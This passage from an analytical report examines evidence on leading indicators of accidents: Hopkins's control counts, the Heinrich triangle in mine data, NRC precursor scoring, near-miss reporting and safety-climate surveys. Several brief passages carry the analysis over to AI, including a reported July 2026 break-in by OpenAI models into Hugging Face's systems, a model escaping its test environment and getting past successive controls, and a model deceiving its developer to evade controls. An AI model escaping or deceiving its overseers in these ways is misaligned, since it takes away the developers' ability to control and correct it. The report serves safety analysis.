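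Hopkins advises counting the failures of controls in use wherever they are frequent enough to give a rate, because each one brings the plant closer to disaster. If such failures are too rare, he says managers should count something earlier in the chain of events, going back only as far as necessary. He gives the example of Chinese coal mines, where he says well over 10,000 miners were dying each year. An increase in safety audits there would not show that safety had improved if just as many miners died.

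Counts of activity are also easy to raise in ways that don't improve safety. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of people trained can honestly increase it by shortening the course, whereas understating the rate of equipment failures would, according to Hopkins, require some dishonesty. But removing an indicator from a bonus scheme also carries risks. At Texas City, the manager responsible for process safety told the CSB that the completion of safety tasks had declined since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003.

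*A literature review on safety performance indicators* (Bellamy and Sol, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, describes several replies to Hopkins. Hudson agreed that controls are important but argued that companies also need to know how threats to a control relate to the eventual consequences. He used a bowtie diagram, which shows a loss of control, such as a leak, at the centre, with its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Controls on both sides are meant to interrupt the path from causes to consequences. Grote likewise argued that no set of indicators can predict safety without sound knowledge of cause and effect.

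These replies identify a gap in Hopkins's position. A count of failed controls gives every failure the same weight, but a failed alarm is much more dangerous where it is the only protection than where two other devices would stop the overflow. To estimate the risk, the plant's managers need to know both how often controls fail and which combinations of failures would cause an accident.

In his reply, Hale reported that when companies set indicators for events that come before accidents, staff report more of those events, and that this seems to help reduce accidents. Hopkins wants managers to reduce the number of failures, but on Hale's evidence, a rising number may mean that people have become more willing to report problems, which would be good. The two views are compatible if a company can tell whether failures or reporting have increased, which it cannot do from a simple count.

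Planned tests are less affected by how readily staff report faults. If a plant tests 200 randomly chosen alarms every month and the number that fail rises from 4 to 16, the increase is probably not due to more diligent reporting. The sample size is known, and the plant does not have to wait for an emergency to find the faults. Hopkins ranks such tests second to failures in use, but their results are easier to compare over time.

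The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to choose and interpret measures rather than what to call them. All sides assume that controls in poor condition make accidents more likely. That is hard to doubt on engineering grounds, but it does not establish that a particular indicator, with its errors and delays, can identify the sites where accidents will happen.

### Evidence from workplace injuries

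Most statistical studies of leading indicators concern ordinary workplace accidents, which happen often enough to be counted. Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues (2024) reviewed this research for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, in *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes*. They searched for studies published in English since 2010 that compared leading indicators with outcomes such as injuries, accidents and days lost. From 4,339 records, they selected 48 studies, including 18 in construction and 13 in energy.

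They judged that 27 of the 48 studies gave evidence that at least some indicators were associated with better outcomes. In 20 the result was unclear, and in one there was no effect. The results varied by type of indicator:

| Type of indicator | Number of studies | Results |
|---|---|---|
| A new guideline, tool or process | 15 | All reported an association, but only 3 reported its statistical significance |
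| Safety climate or culture | 5 | All reported a favourable association, and 4 reported its statistical significance |
| Audits and inspections | 2 | Both reported statistical significance, but one found no relationship |
| Monitoring of safety | 1 | A statistically significant relationship |
| Several types together | 25 | 16 reported statistically significant relationships |

The evidence is weaker than it may seem from the count of 27 positive studies and one negative study. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues rated the risk of bias as very low in none of the studies, low in 7, moderate in 27 and high in 14. The studies also differed so much in their methods and measures that the reviewers could not combine them into an estimate of how well any indicator works.

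A study could count as positive even if most of its results were not. Thirty-six of the 48 studies measured more than one outcome, and many also tested several indicators. If researchers compared five worthless indicators with four outcomes, and the 20 comparisons were independent, they would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one significant result in the favourable direction. None of the 48 studies showed an effect in every analysis.

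All 48 studies were observational, meaning that the researchers did not randomly assign companies to use an indicator or a safety measure. The reviewers emphasise that such studies are poor evidence of cause and effect. This matters less for prediction, because an indicator can give a useful warning without causing accidents. Prediction mainly requires researchers to measure the indicator first and the accidents afterwards, and many of the studies did not do this.

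Seventeen of the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured indicators and outcomes over the same period. If sites with more safety training have fewer injuries, the training may have prevented them, but sites that are already safe may also have more time to train people. If a serious accident in January leads to extra inspections in February, data for the whole year may show that the most inspected sites had the most accidents, even if inspections prevent accidents. Only five were cohort studies, which follow a group over time and are better suited to testing predictions.

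Another twelve studies compared outcomes before and after a change, such as the introduction of a new safety tool. Companies are most likely to make such a change after a bad year, and a bad year is often partly bad luck. A site that averages four injuries a year will occasionally have eight. If its managers respond with a checklist that has no effect, they should still expect about four injuries the next year, and the checklist will seem to have halved the injury rate.

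Unpublished studies could further change what the evidence shows. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues point out that companies may hold unpublished data showing that their indicators work. Companies may just as well hold data showing that the indicators don't work, which they have little reason to publish. The reviewers also could not obtain 50 of the 266 papers they wanted to read in full.

These findings don't show that leading indicators are useless. Hallowell and his colleagues found that much of the variation in construction injury rates is luck, so even a good indicator will often have an unclear result. The evidence on audits and inspections is especially thin, with one study on each side, so it doesn't justify trusting or dismissing them. Many studies also covered only one company, or an indicator that only one company or industry used. A positive result at a building firm would be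 weak evidence that the indicator works at a refinery, and even weaker evidence that it works at a software company.

### Evidence from leaks and major accidents

For major accidents, the direct evidence is weaker still. Bellamy and Sol advised the Dutch government on whether inspectors could use indicators to judge how well companies control major hazards, drawing on a list of about 400 articles as well as guidance from regulators and industry. They reported that research had not yet found significant quantitative relationships between the measures and the outcomes. They also quoted the Health and Safety Laboratory, a British research body, which found in 2007 "no concrete evidence" that using performance indicators improved system safety.

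Later reviews from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands were not much more encouraging. Swuste and colleagues (2016) concluded that nobody had yet found a "silver bullet" among process safety indicators. In *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) observed that the large literature on the subject contained little empirical research. If leading indicators measure the causes on the left of the bowtie and lagging indicators the consequences on the right, the two should be connected, but the Delft researchers found that nobody had demonstrated this.

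One of the few direct tests comes from Norway's offshore oil and gas industry. Installations there report how often emergency shutdown valves, fire detectors, pressure safety valves and other safety equipment fail tests. These failure rates measure the controls themselves, much as Hopkins recommends. According to Bellamy and Sol, Vinnem and colleagues (2010) found no significant correlation between these rates and leaks of oil and gas.

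This result is less damaging than it first appears, because much of this equipment does not prevent leaks. A fire detector or an emergency shutdown valve limits the harm after something has gone wrong, so it belongs on the right of the bowtie. Faulty fire detectors give no direct reason to expect more leaks, though they might make a leak more likely to end in disaster. The study could detect a link only if poor results reflected a general neglect of maintenance that also affected pipes and joints. Bellamy and Sol's summary does not give the number of installations or the size of the correlation, and if there were few installations, the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

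The finding counts against the common assumption that good test results for one group of controls show that a plant is safe in general. To learn whether leaks are becoming more likely, a company would do better to measure what prevents them, such as the condition of its pipes.

Leaks are only a proxy for disasters. Bellamy and Sol report that Britain's Energy Institute examined in 2005 whether small releases of dangerous material predict large ones, and concluded that they do not predict them very well. A dripping pump and a ruptured pipeline may have quite different causes, so an indicator could predict the number of leaks well but, like an injury rate, be a poor guide to the chance of an explosion. The number of leaks that could have become large after one or two further failures is likely to be more informative than the total.

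The Dutch Labour Inspectorate analysed incidents at chemical sites between 2008 and 2010, and found that companies had broken their legal obligations in around half of them. Some of those breaches were failures in the safety management system. As a warning sign, breaches therefore had a sensitivity of about 50%, but the analysis does not give their false alarm rate. If half of the sites without an accident were also breaking the rules, a breach would predict nothing. A fair comparison would also have to allow for inspectors looking much harder for breaches after an accident.

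Indicators also miss problems that nobody can detect. In more than half of the incidents in the Dutch analysis, the plant gave no indication that something had begun to go wrong. A company that counts only the deviations it can see may have good figures because its instruments are missing or broken. At Texas City, a gauge showed the level in the tower falling while the tower was overfilling.

Evidence is scarce partly because the features that make indicators useful to one company make them hard for researchers to test. Bellamy and Sol recommend that a company design indicators for its own site and revise them as it learns. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues reach a similar view for workplace safety, and suggest that indicators may currently be most useful for checking that a company's own main controls still work. But to study whether indicators predict accidents, researchers need many sites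 to measure the same thing in the same way for years. If every plant defines a critical alarm differently and changes its definition after two years, researchers cannot combine the results.

The indicators must also distinguish between sites. Bellamy and Sol cite Stough's study of a large energy industry dataset, which found that the most meaningful indicators are those on which organisations' scores differ. If every refinery reports that it completes 100% of its alarm tests on time, the figure cannot help predict which refinery will have the next explosion. Bellamy and Sol advise a company whose indicators are always on target to look for new ones.

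## Near misses and precursor events

Near misses are another possible source of warning, since they can happen even at a plant that completes every alarm test on time. They are usually far more common than the accidents they resemble, but they predict those accidents only if the two share causes. People who survive a near miss also often conclude that they were safe all along.

### One fire, four descriptions

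In March 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to check a wall for air leaks. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems on one reactor. Operators shut the reactor down by hand and cooled it with pumps that normally did other jobs, and the core was not damaged.

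The fire was a minor accident because it destroyed equipment but did not release radiation from a damaged core. It also caused controls to fail. It was a near miss because only the improvised cooling prevented core damage, and a precursor because losing the cooling systems is a known step toward core damage.

In other cases, only one of the terms applies. A backup generator that cannot start is a failed control and a precursor even if nobody needs it that month, but few people would call it a near miss. A brick that just misses a worker at a refinery is a near miss, but not a precursor of an explosion. People can also classify the same event differently depending on which harm concerns them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, which was an accident for Hugging Face but a precursor for someone worried about a permanent loss of human control over AI.

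### The accident triangle

The best-known claim about small events dates from the 1930s, when the American safety researcher Herbert Heinrich analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents. He reported that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents with no injury, and drew these as a triangle. Many companies have since assumed that reducing the incidents at the bottom will reduce the major injuries at the top in proportion.

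*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) describes two main objections to the triangle. Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. More importantly, a ratio between two kinds of event does not show that they have the same causes. The safety writer Fred Manuele argued that deaths and severe injuries often occur without warning from lesser incidents. If so, preventing lesser incidents would not prevent those deaths and injuries. Studies that compare the causes of minor and major accidents have reached conflicting results.

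In American mines, the main causes of death differ greatly from the main causes of less severe incidents. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) lists the most common causes of incidents at different levels of severity from 2000 to 2012. Handling materials caused 34% of lost-time injuries, which kept miners off work or on restricted duties. It was not among the ten most common causes of death, the tenth of which accounted for only 1.3% of deaths. A mine that eliminated every handling injury could therefore cut its lost-time injuries by a third and barely change the risk of a death. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, was the leading cause of death, at 29%, but accounted for 10% of lost-time injuries and only 0.4% of recorded near misses.

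### What the mine records predict

Small events could still predict large ones without sharing their immediate causes, for example if both are more common at badly run mines. Yorio and Moore tested this with records from 27,446 mines over the same 13 years. They compared the number of incidents at each mine in one year with whether anyone died there in the next, so the indicator came before the outcome. The records included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

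The table gives the factor by which each additional incident multiplied the odds of a fatal accident the following year. The last column adjusts for hours worked at the mine and for the other types of incident.

| Incident in the previous year | Factor on its own | Factor after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
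| Less serious reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the apparent predictive power came from exposure. Large mines have more of every kind of incident, including deaths, and doubling the hours worked raised the odds of a fatal accident by about 70%. After adjustment, each near miss raised the odds by only 2%, so ten more would raise them by about 22%. In Yorio and Moore's data, a mine had a fatal accident in roughly one year out of 300, so ten more near misses would raise the yearly risk from about 0.33% to 0.41%. That difference hardly helps a manager decide which mine to inspect.

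Even that small effect may be due to differences between underground and surface mines, because the analysis did not adjust for the type of mine. The "near misses" are events that the law requires mines to report, and 73% were roof falls. Nearly half of the mines produced sand and gravel, usually at the surface, where there is no roof to fall. A high near-miss count may therefore partly indicate that a mine is underground, and underground mines may also be more dangerous in other ways.

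The data partly support the triangle. Permanently disabling injuries predicted deaths best and near misses worst, as Heinrich's followers would expect. On the unadjusted figures, about 25 near misses raise the odds of a death as much as one disabling injury. (Moore and colleagues give 83, but they add the increases together, whereas odds ratios multiply.) However, injuries that led to lost workdays predicted deaths less well than milder injuries that led to none. The pattern was clearer when the researchers grouped mines by total days lost. After adjustment for hours, mines that lost more than 100 days had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year as mines that lost none. But the researchers chose these groups after trying several groupings, which tends to exaggerate the effect.

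Moore and colleagues conclude, with caveats, that lower-severity events predict deaths. Their paper uses the same records as the earlier study, so it is not independent confirmation. The more useful lesson for other industries is that a raw count of incidents mostly reflects the size of the operation, and that events closer to the feared outcome are more informative.

### Turning an event into a probability

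An analyst can rate each event by how close it came to disaster, instead of counting all events equally. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this for nuclear plants since soon after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, in which a reactor core partly melted. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates the probability that an event, once it had happened, would lead to core damage.

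Plants must report certain faults and shutdowns to the regulator. A contractor screens these reports and discards about 85%. For the rest, analysts may use a computer model of the plant that contains the possible sequences of failures and the probability of each. They mark the equipment that broke as broken in the model, then calculate how likely the remaining controls were to fail too.

Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside electricity. The plant has two backup generators, each with a 1 in 50 chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the staff cannot restore power before the core overheats. Assuming that these failures are independent, the probability of core damage depends on what was already broken:

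| State of the plant when outside power fails | Calculation | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators in normal condition | 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Generator A already broken | 1 × 1/50 × 1/10 | 1 in 500 |
| Both generators already broken | 1 × 1 × 1/10 | 1 in 10 |

If generator A was broken but generator B started normally and nothing else went wrong, the result would still be 1 in 500, because the analyst gives generator B its usual chance of failing even though it worked. This event would qualify as what NRC calls a significant precursor, which has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. At the Catawba plant in South Carolina in 1996, outside power failed during a storm and one generator could not supply its equipment for nearly two and a half hours. NRC's much more detailed model also gave 1 in 500 for that event.

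The method also works when no storm occurs. If generator A is broken for a month and the chance of losing outside power that month is 1 in 400, the probability of core damage is 1/400 × 1/500, or 1 in 200,000. With a working generator it would be 1 in 10 million. The difference is about 5 in a million, and NRC counts a faulty condition as a precursor at 1 in a million. Several real generator faults in 2024, at plants including Susquehanna, North Anna and FitzPatrick, fell between 1 and 10 in a million on NRC's scale.

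These scores let the NRC track trends in serious danger without waiting for a meltdown. It lists 12 significant precursors in the 1980s, three in the 1990s and one since, at Davis-Besse in 2002. Over one recent decade it recorded 138 precursors of all severities, which is enough to calculate a rate.

But a score can be wrong if the model behind it treats related failures as independent. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, two circuit breakers that should have shut down the reactor automatically failed, and an operator shut it down by hand about three seconds later. If each breaker failed independently once in 1,000 attempts, both would fail together once in a million. They failed together twice in three days because the same latch mechanism was sticking in both. Models can also omit types of danger. Most of the NRC's plant models still do not include fires inside the plant, although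 the Browns Ferry fire has the highest score of any event discussed here, at 40%. Analysts have to assess such risks separately.

A high score also does not necessarily identify the next accident. In September 1977 a pressure relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the core was damaged. The NRC later scored the Davis-Besse event at 1 in 1,000, which was barely significant and far below Browns Ferry. A regulator ranking events by score would have investigated many others first. The more useful warning was that this type of valve could stick open, and an engineer could have passed that on to every plant that used one.

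An AI developer could apply the same reasoning to a model that escapes from its test environment, by asking which controls remained and how often each one fails. At present, the developer would have to guess many of these failure rates. It would also need to be especially careful about multiplying them, since a model that can get past one control may be able to get past the next.

### Why a near miss can look like good news

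In a near miss, one control fails but something else prevents the harm. That is reassuring only if the harm was prevented by a reliable safeguard rather than by luck. People often notice only that nothing bad happened.

In experiments published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful manager than to the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants directed an imaginary Mars rover, and those who had learned of earlier near misses were more willing to drive it through dangerous weather. Because the scenarios were invented, the experiments show a tendency in judgement but do not measure how often it causes real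 accidents.

An organisation can come to treat a departure from a safety standard as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster, even if nobody is reckless or breaks a rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, engineers had found erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

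Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. The 24 earlier flights without a disaster were weak evidence of safety, because by the rule of three they rule out only risks above about 12% per flight. The erosion was direct evidence that the seals were not working as designed.

### Normalization of deviance at AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the same process. It identifies four mechanisms in earlier disasters: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organisational structures that stop warnings from reaching decision-makers, and oversight that loses its independence. It illustrates these with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 2018 and 2019 crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing employees acting on behalf of the aviation regulator did much of the safety analysis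 that the regulator was supposed to oversee.

AI companies compete to release models quickly. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, people take this as evidence that the model is safe and the tests are adequate, which makes it harder to demand stricter tests for the next model. Safety researchers have left several companies and said publicly that products took priority over safety. The companies also write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety rules.

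The argument about past success is the most convincing, because a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Barkett and colleagues recommend fresh evidence of safety for each generation of models, which makes sense whether or not companies are drifting towards disaster.

Barkett and colleagues' evidence does not show that the four mechanisms predict failure. They chose three cases that investigators had documented exceptionally well, all of which ended in disaster, and did not compare them with organisations that had the same features and stayed safe. Commercial pressure exists at nearly every company, including airlines that go decades without a fatal crash. A sign that appears almost everywhere has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however often investigators find it after accidents. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases cannot show how often these mechanisms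 lead to failure, and that "consistency is not proof". A researcher's resignation or a revised safety policy could be a sign of drift, or of a company that is learning.

Researchers could use published revisions of safety policies to test whether a company is learning or normalising risk. A company that is learning would change its rules when it discovers something new about safety, while one that is normalising risk would loosen them in response to a competitor's actions. This test would improve on case studies, but a competitor's release and a new safety finding may arrive in the same month, and a handful of companies will provide few revisions to compare.

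Normalization of deviance is also difficult to apply to a young industry. NASA's engineers had a specification that the shuttle's seals failed to meet. AI companies often have no settled standard to depart from, so an outsider may not be able to tell whether a practice is deviant or merely new. A company can make drift easier to detect by writing down in advance what result would make it stop.

### Close approaches at Washington's airport

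On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following a route along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below a landing plane. The aircraft collided above that limit, at about 278 feet.

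Close approaches between commercial planes and helicopters were routine there. Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators counted 15,214 from October 2021 to December 2024, out of 944,179 commercial flights to and from the airport. In 85 of them, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) chair Homendy (2026) told Congress that pilots and controllers had also filed reports of close calls, some involving the same runway. Several described problems that the investigation later found, including helicopters flying too high. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to review the helicopter routes every year but could produce no record of doing so. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to review the available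 data and its failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause of the accident.

Three years with more than 15,000 close approaches and no collision could not establish that the arrangement was safe. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a risk of up to about 1 in 5,000 for each approach. At 390 approaches a month, that would mean a collision roughly every 13 months, though the airport's longer history suggested a lower risk.

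Controllers regularly let helicopter pilots take responsibility for seeing and avoiding planes. Homendy explains that this had worked so often that controllers expected it to, and could find it harder to notice when it failed. Automatic alerts were little help, since an earlier study estimated that 81% to 87% of such alerts were nuisance alerts. In the half hour before the collision, an alert could be heard during 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions. The controller responded about six seconds after the final alert began, but the aircraft collided about 20 seconds later.

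The route left a gap of 75 feet, which a helicopter flying slightly too high would use up, and the close approaches showed that aircraft regularly came near each other. These facts were enough to justify acting, although one airport's record cannot show how well close approaches predict collisions elsewhere. When the path from a precursor to an accident is this short and well understood, a regulator can justify acting without first proving a statistical link.

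### Whether anyone collects near misses in AI

Aviation's voluntary reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs the system instead of the FAA and removes the names of people who report, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish them. A similar scheme for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* suggests that an AI scheme could also struggle to attract companies, because developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details.

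Public AI databases are a limited source of information on near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses as well as harmful events, but it relies on public submissions, and outsiders seldom hear about a near miss inside a company. MIT's tracker rates the incidents in that database by how serious the harm was. An incident in which a model got past four of five controls but hurt nobody would presumably receive a low rating, whereas NRC's method would give it a high one.

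Legal duties to report incidents mostly begin once harm has occurred. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harms such as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Most of the events that California's law covers also involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, which can in some circumstances count even if no one is hurt. New York's legislature passed a broader definition in June 2025 that could include the failure of a control. The governor signed the law that December after agreeing to amendments to bring it closer to California's, which probably narrowed the reporting duty.

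In other industries, companies must usually report severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. This arrangement suits industries with enough accidents to learn from. In AI, a developer can often keep the most informative events to itself, and a regulator who receives only reports of harm cannot calculate how often controls fail before harm occurs.

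## Safety culture surveys and warnings from staff

Employees often know about near misses and failed controls that their company never discloses. Researchers can survey them or count the warnings they volunteer. Survey scores correlate modestly with later incidents. The value of warnings is less certain, because employees warn of many dangers that never lead to an accident and sometimes stay silent about those that do.

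### Culture, climate and dissent

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that shapes how an organisation deals with danger. The term entered the nuclear industry through an international inquiry into the 1986 Chernobyl accident (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014, *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*). Culture is hard to measure. *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions* (Branch and Olson, 2011) describes several levels of culture, from written policies and daily behaviour down to assumptions and largely unconscious emotional needs, and concludes that observers cannot readily see some of the most powerful parts and employees cannot reliably describe them.

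Safety climate, a narrower concept than safety culture, is what staff say, usually in a survey, about how safety is treated where they work. Researchers typically ask people how far they agree with statements such as "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site", then average the answers for each site. Many studies called "safety culture surveys" therefore measure climate. Studying culture takes interviews and long observation as well.

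Dissent occurs when an individual employee tells a manager, a regulator or a journalist that something is wrong, or resigns over it. Researchers usually measure dissent by counting such warnings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the warnings it receives allegations, and defines them as claims that nobody has yet confirmed.

At a large site, one person's dissent barely changes the average survey score. If one engineer among 1,000 employees discovers a dangerous fault and changes her answer from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, the site's average falls by 0.004.

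### A survey of 62 industrial sites

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) is an unusually direct test of whether safety climate predicts industrial accidents. The researchers surveyed staff at a multinational manufacturer online in 2007. About half of the 16,000 people invited replied, and the analysis covered 7,728 employees at 62 sites. Employees rated 12 statements, for example on whether managers' audits focused on process safety and whether the site had systems to prevent large backlogs. The researchers compared each site's average ratings with its incidents in the year before the survey and the year after. They counted environmental releases, fires and explosions, and property damage at several levels of severity, but left out the most severe level because such events were too rare.

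Sites whose staff thought the housekeeping was good had fewer mid-level environmental releases in the following year, with a correlation of −0.42. The correlation with releases in the previous year was weaker, at −0.28. These sites also had fewer minor fires and explosions in the following year, with a correlation of −0.44.

These figures are less impressive given how many correlations the researchers calculated. Their table for environmental releases contains 96, of which 7 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5. Across all three kinds of incident, 15 of 288 correlations were significant, against about 14 expected by chance. Of the 144 that concern incidents after the survey, 5 were significant, against about 7 expected.

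Some evidence suggests that the results were not pure chance. All 15 significant correlations were in the expected direction, and 14 came from two of the 12 statements, on housekeeping and on the prompt correction of safety problems. Random, independent results would be scattered among the statements, and about half would have the wrong sign. But these results were not independent, so a single coincidence could produce several significant correlations. A fire that damaged property counted under both headings, and sites with many incidents in one year probably had many in the next.

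A few sites may also have strongly affected the results. The average site had 9 near misses involving releases in the year after the survey, but the standard deviation was 46, so a small number of sites had far more than the rest. The tables give numbers of incidents rather than rates, so one large, old site with many leaks and a lot of mess could create much of the correlation by itself.

The most plausible lesson is that surveys should ask about things workers can easily observe. Answers about whether managers focused on process safety, or whether operators could shut down equipment, were almost unrelated to incidents. Payne and colleagues suspect that the average worker cannot tell whether every component is in good condition but can easily see whether the workplace is cared for. They also note that the company had a strong safety record and most sites scored well, which left little variation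 in which to find a relationship.

### A survey of American nuclear plants

Morrow and colleagues found more consistent results at nuclear plants. In the summer of 2010, researchers contacted about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 sites, or 97% of the operating plants in the United States. They received 2,876 usable replies, an average of 46 per site. The final measure used 60 statements on subjects such as management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns and the quality of training.

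The study compared each site's average score with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. A negative correlation means sites with better scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Performance measure | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Staff allegations to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
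| Inspection findings that suggest a wider weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Such findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Such findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring weaknesses that the plant has not dealt with adequately | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
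| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injury rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Six of the 11 correlations were significant in the same year (2010) and seven of the 11 in the next (2011). About one of the 22 would be expected to be significant by chance. The average correlation was −0.26 for 2010 and −0.27 for 2011, so the overall score was about as closely related to later performance as to current performance. The study describes the same-year links as stronger and more consistent, which fits its separate analysis of the survey's nine subjects.

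The 2011 figures are a better test of prediction because they cover a period after the survey. The 2010 figures include the months before it, so an emergency shutdown in March could have made staff more critical in July. However, a plant that performed badly in 2010 probably also did so in 2011, and the researchers did not test whether the survey improved on a forecast from 2010 performance alone.

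Some of the outcomes also overlap with what the survey measured. Inspectors can attribute a fault to a broader category of weakness, and the NRC regards those categories as related to safety culture, so a link between the survey and these findings is partly built in. Shutdowns, lost output and chemical impurities depend much less on an inspector's opinion, and all three correlated significantly with the survey in the following year. Consistent with the experience at Texas City, the injury rate did not correlate significantly with the survey in either year, although it came close in 2011.

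Some parts of the survey were not useful. Employees gave an average of 6.54 out of 7 to statements about their personal responsibility for safety, such as their duty to raise concerns. Almost everyone agreed, so the answers barely distinguished one plant from another. The training score had a correlation of −0.46 with unplanned shutdowns in 2010 but only −0.09 in 2011. Comparing nine subjects with 11 outcomes over two years produced 198 such correlations, and the strongest in one year would often be weaker the next.

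The study is good evidence that staff opinions help predict how well a plant will run. None of the outcomes it measured was a reactor accident, so it cannot show how well those opinions predict a disaster.

### Whether climate predicts injuries or injuries change climate

Staff may give a company low safety scores because they expect an accident or because they remember a previous one. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) distinguished these explanations by pooling earlier studies according to whether they counted injuries from before or after the survey.

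Past injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with a group's later safety climate score, based on 10 sets of results, and climate scores had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries, based on 11. The ranges of uncertainty overlap heavily, so the difference may be due to chance. An earlier review by Clarke found the opposite order, with −0.22 for past injuries and −0.33 for later ones. Both effects are probably real, but neither is clearly stronger.

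The link between safety climate and later injuries weakened as researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Staff, equipment and managers change, so survey results gradually become outdated. The link also varied widely between studies. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation in a given setting could lie between −0.65 and 0.18, so climate may not predict injuries at all in some workplaces.

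Survey questions can also create a false link between safety climate and injuries. Some questionnaires ask about things other than climate, such as how dangerous the job is. Beus and colleagues found that scores on questionnaires with more of this unrelated content were more strongly linked to past injuries. Roofers may report more danger than office workers and also have more injuries, even if their managers are equally careful.

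Unreported injuries may have the opposite effect and hide a real link. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that American employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear punishment or losing rewards. If that fear is most common at sites with a poor safety climate, a survey that correctly identifies those sites will seem to have failed because of detection bias.

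*How is safety climate formed*, a later meta-analysis by He and colleagues (2019), describes safety climate as a robust predictor of safety outcomes. "Robust" is fair if it means that several reviews have found the same relationship, but the relationship is weak. If an inspector flagged the half of sites with the worst scores, a correlation of −0.24 would mean that about 58% of the flagged sites had an injury rate above the median, compared with 42% of the others, assuming that scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve. A flag would therefore raise a 5% risk of failure to only about 7%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

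Companies should also be careful about treating a rising score as progress. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* uses surveys of manufacturing employees taken at the start of a safety programme and again a year later. Employees' views on the importance of training predicted how safely people behaved, but changes in climate scores did not necessarily match changes in behaviour.

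### Two surveys shortly before disasters

BP's Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig both had safety surveys shortly before they exploded. The Texas City survey found serious problems at the site, while the Deepwater Horizon survey was mostly favourable.

In late 2004, the head of the Texas City refinery hired consultants from the Telos Group to find out the "brutal facts" about safety there. The CSB's report on the refinery's March 2005 explosion describes what they learned. Employees told them that dangerous equipment stayed in use because a unit "cannot come down now". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about a catastrophe. The consultants said they had never seen such intense worry about catastrophic events among the people closest to the equipment. Contractors pointed out hazards they said they would not find at neighbouring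 plants.

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon rig and was using it to drill a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. According to the trade publication Energy Voice, Transocean had commissioned Lloyd's Register in November 2009 to review its safety culture. The reviewers surveyed the rig from 12 to 16 March 2010. The well blew out on 20 April, killing 11 people. *Changing Business as Usual*, by the government's Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the disaster, summarises the survey.

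| | Texas City refinery | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|
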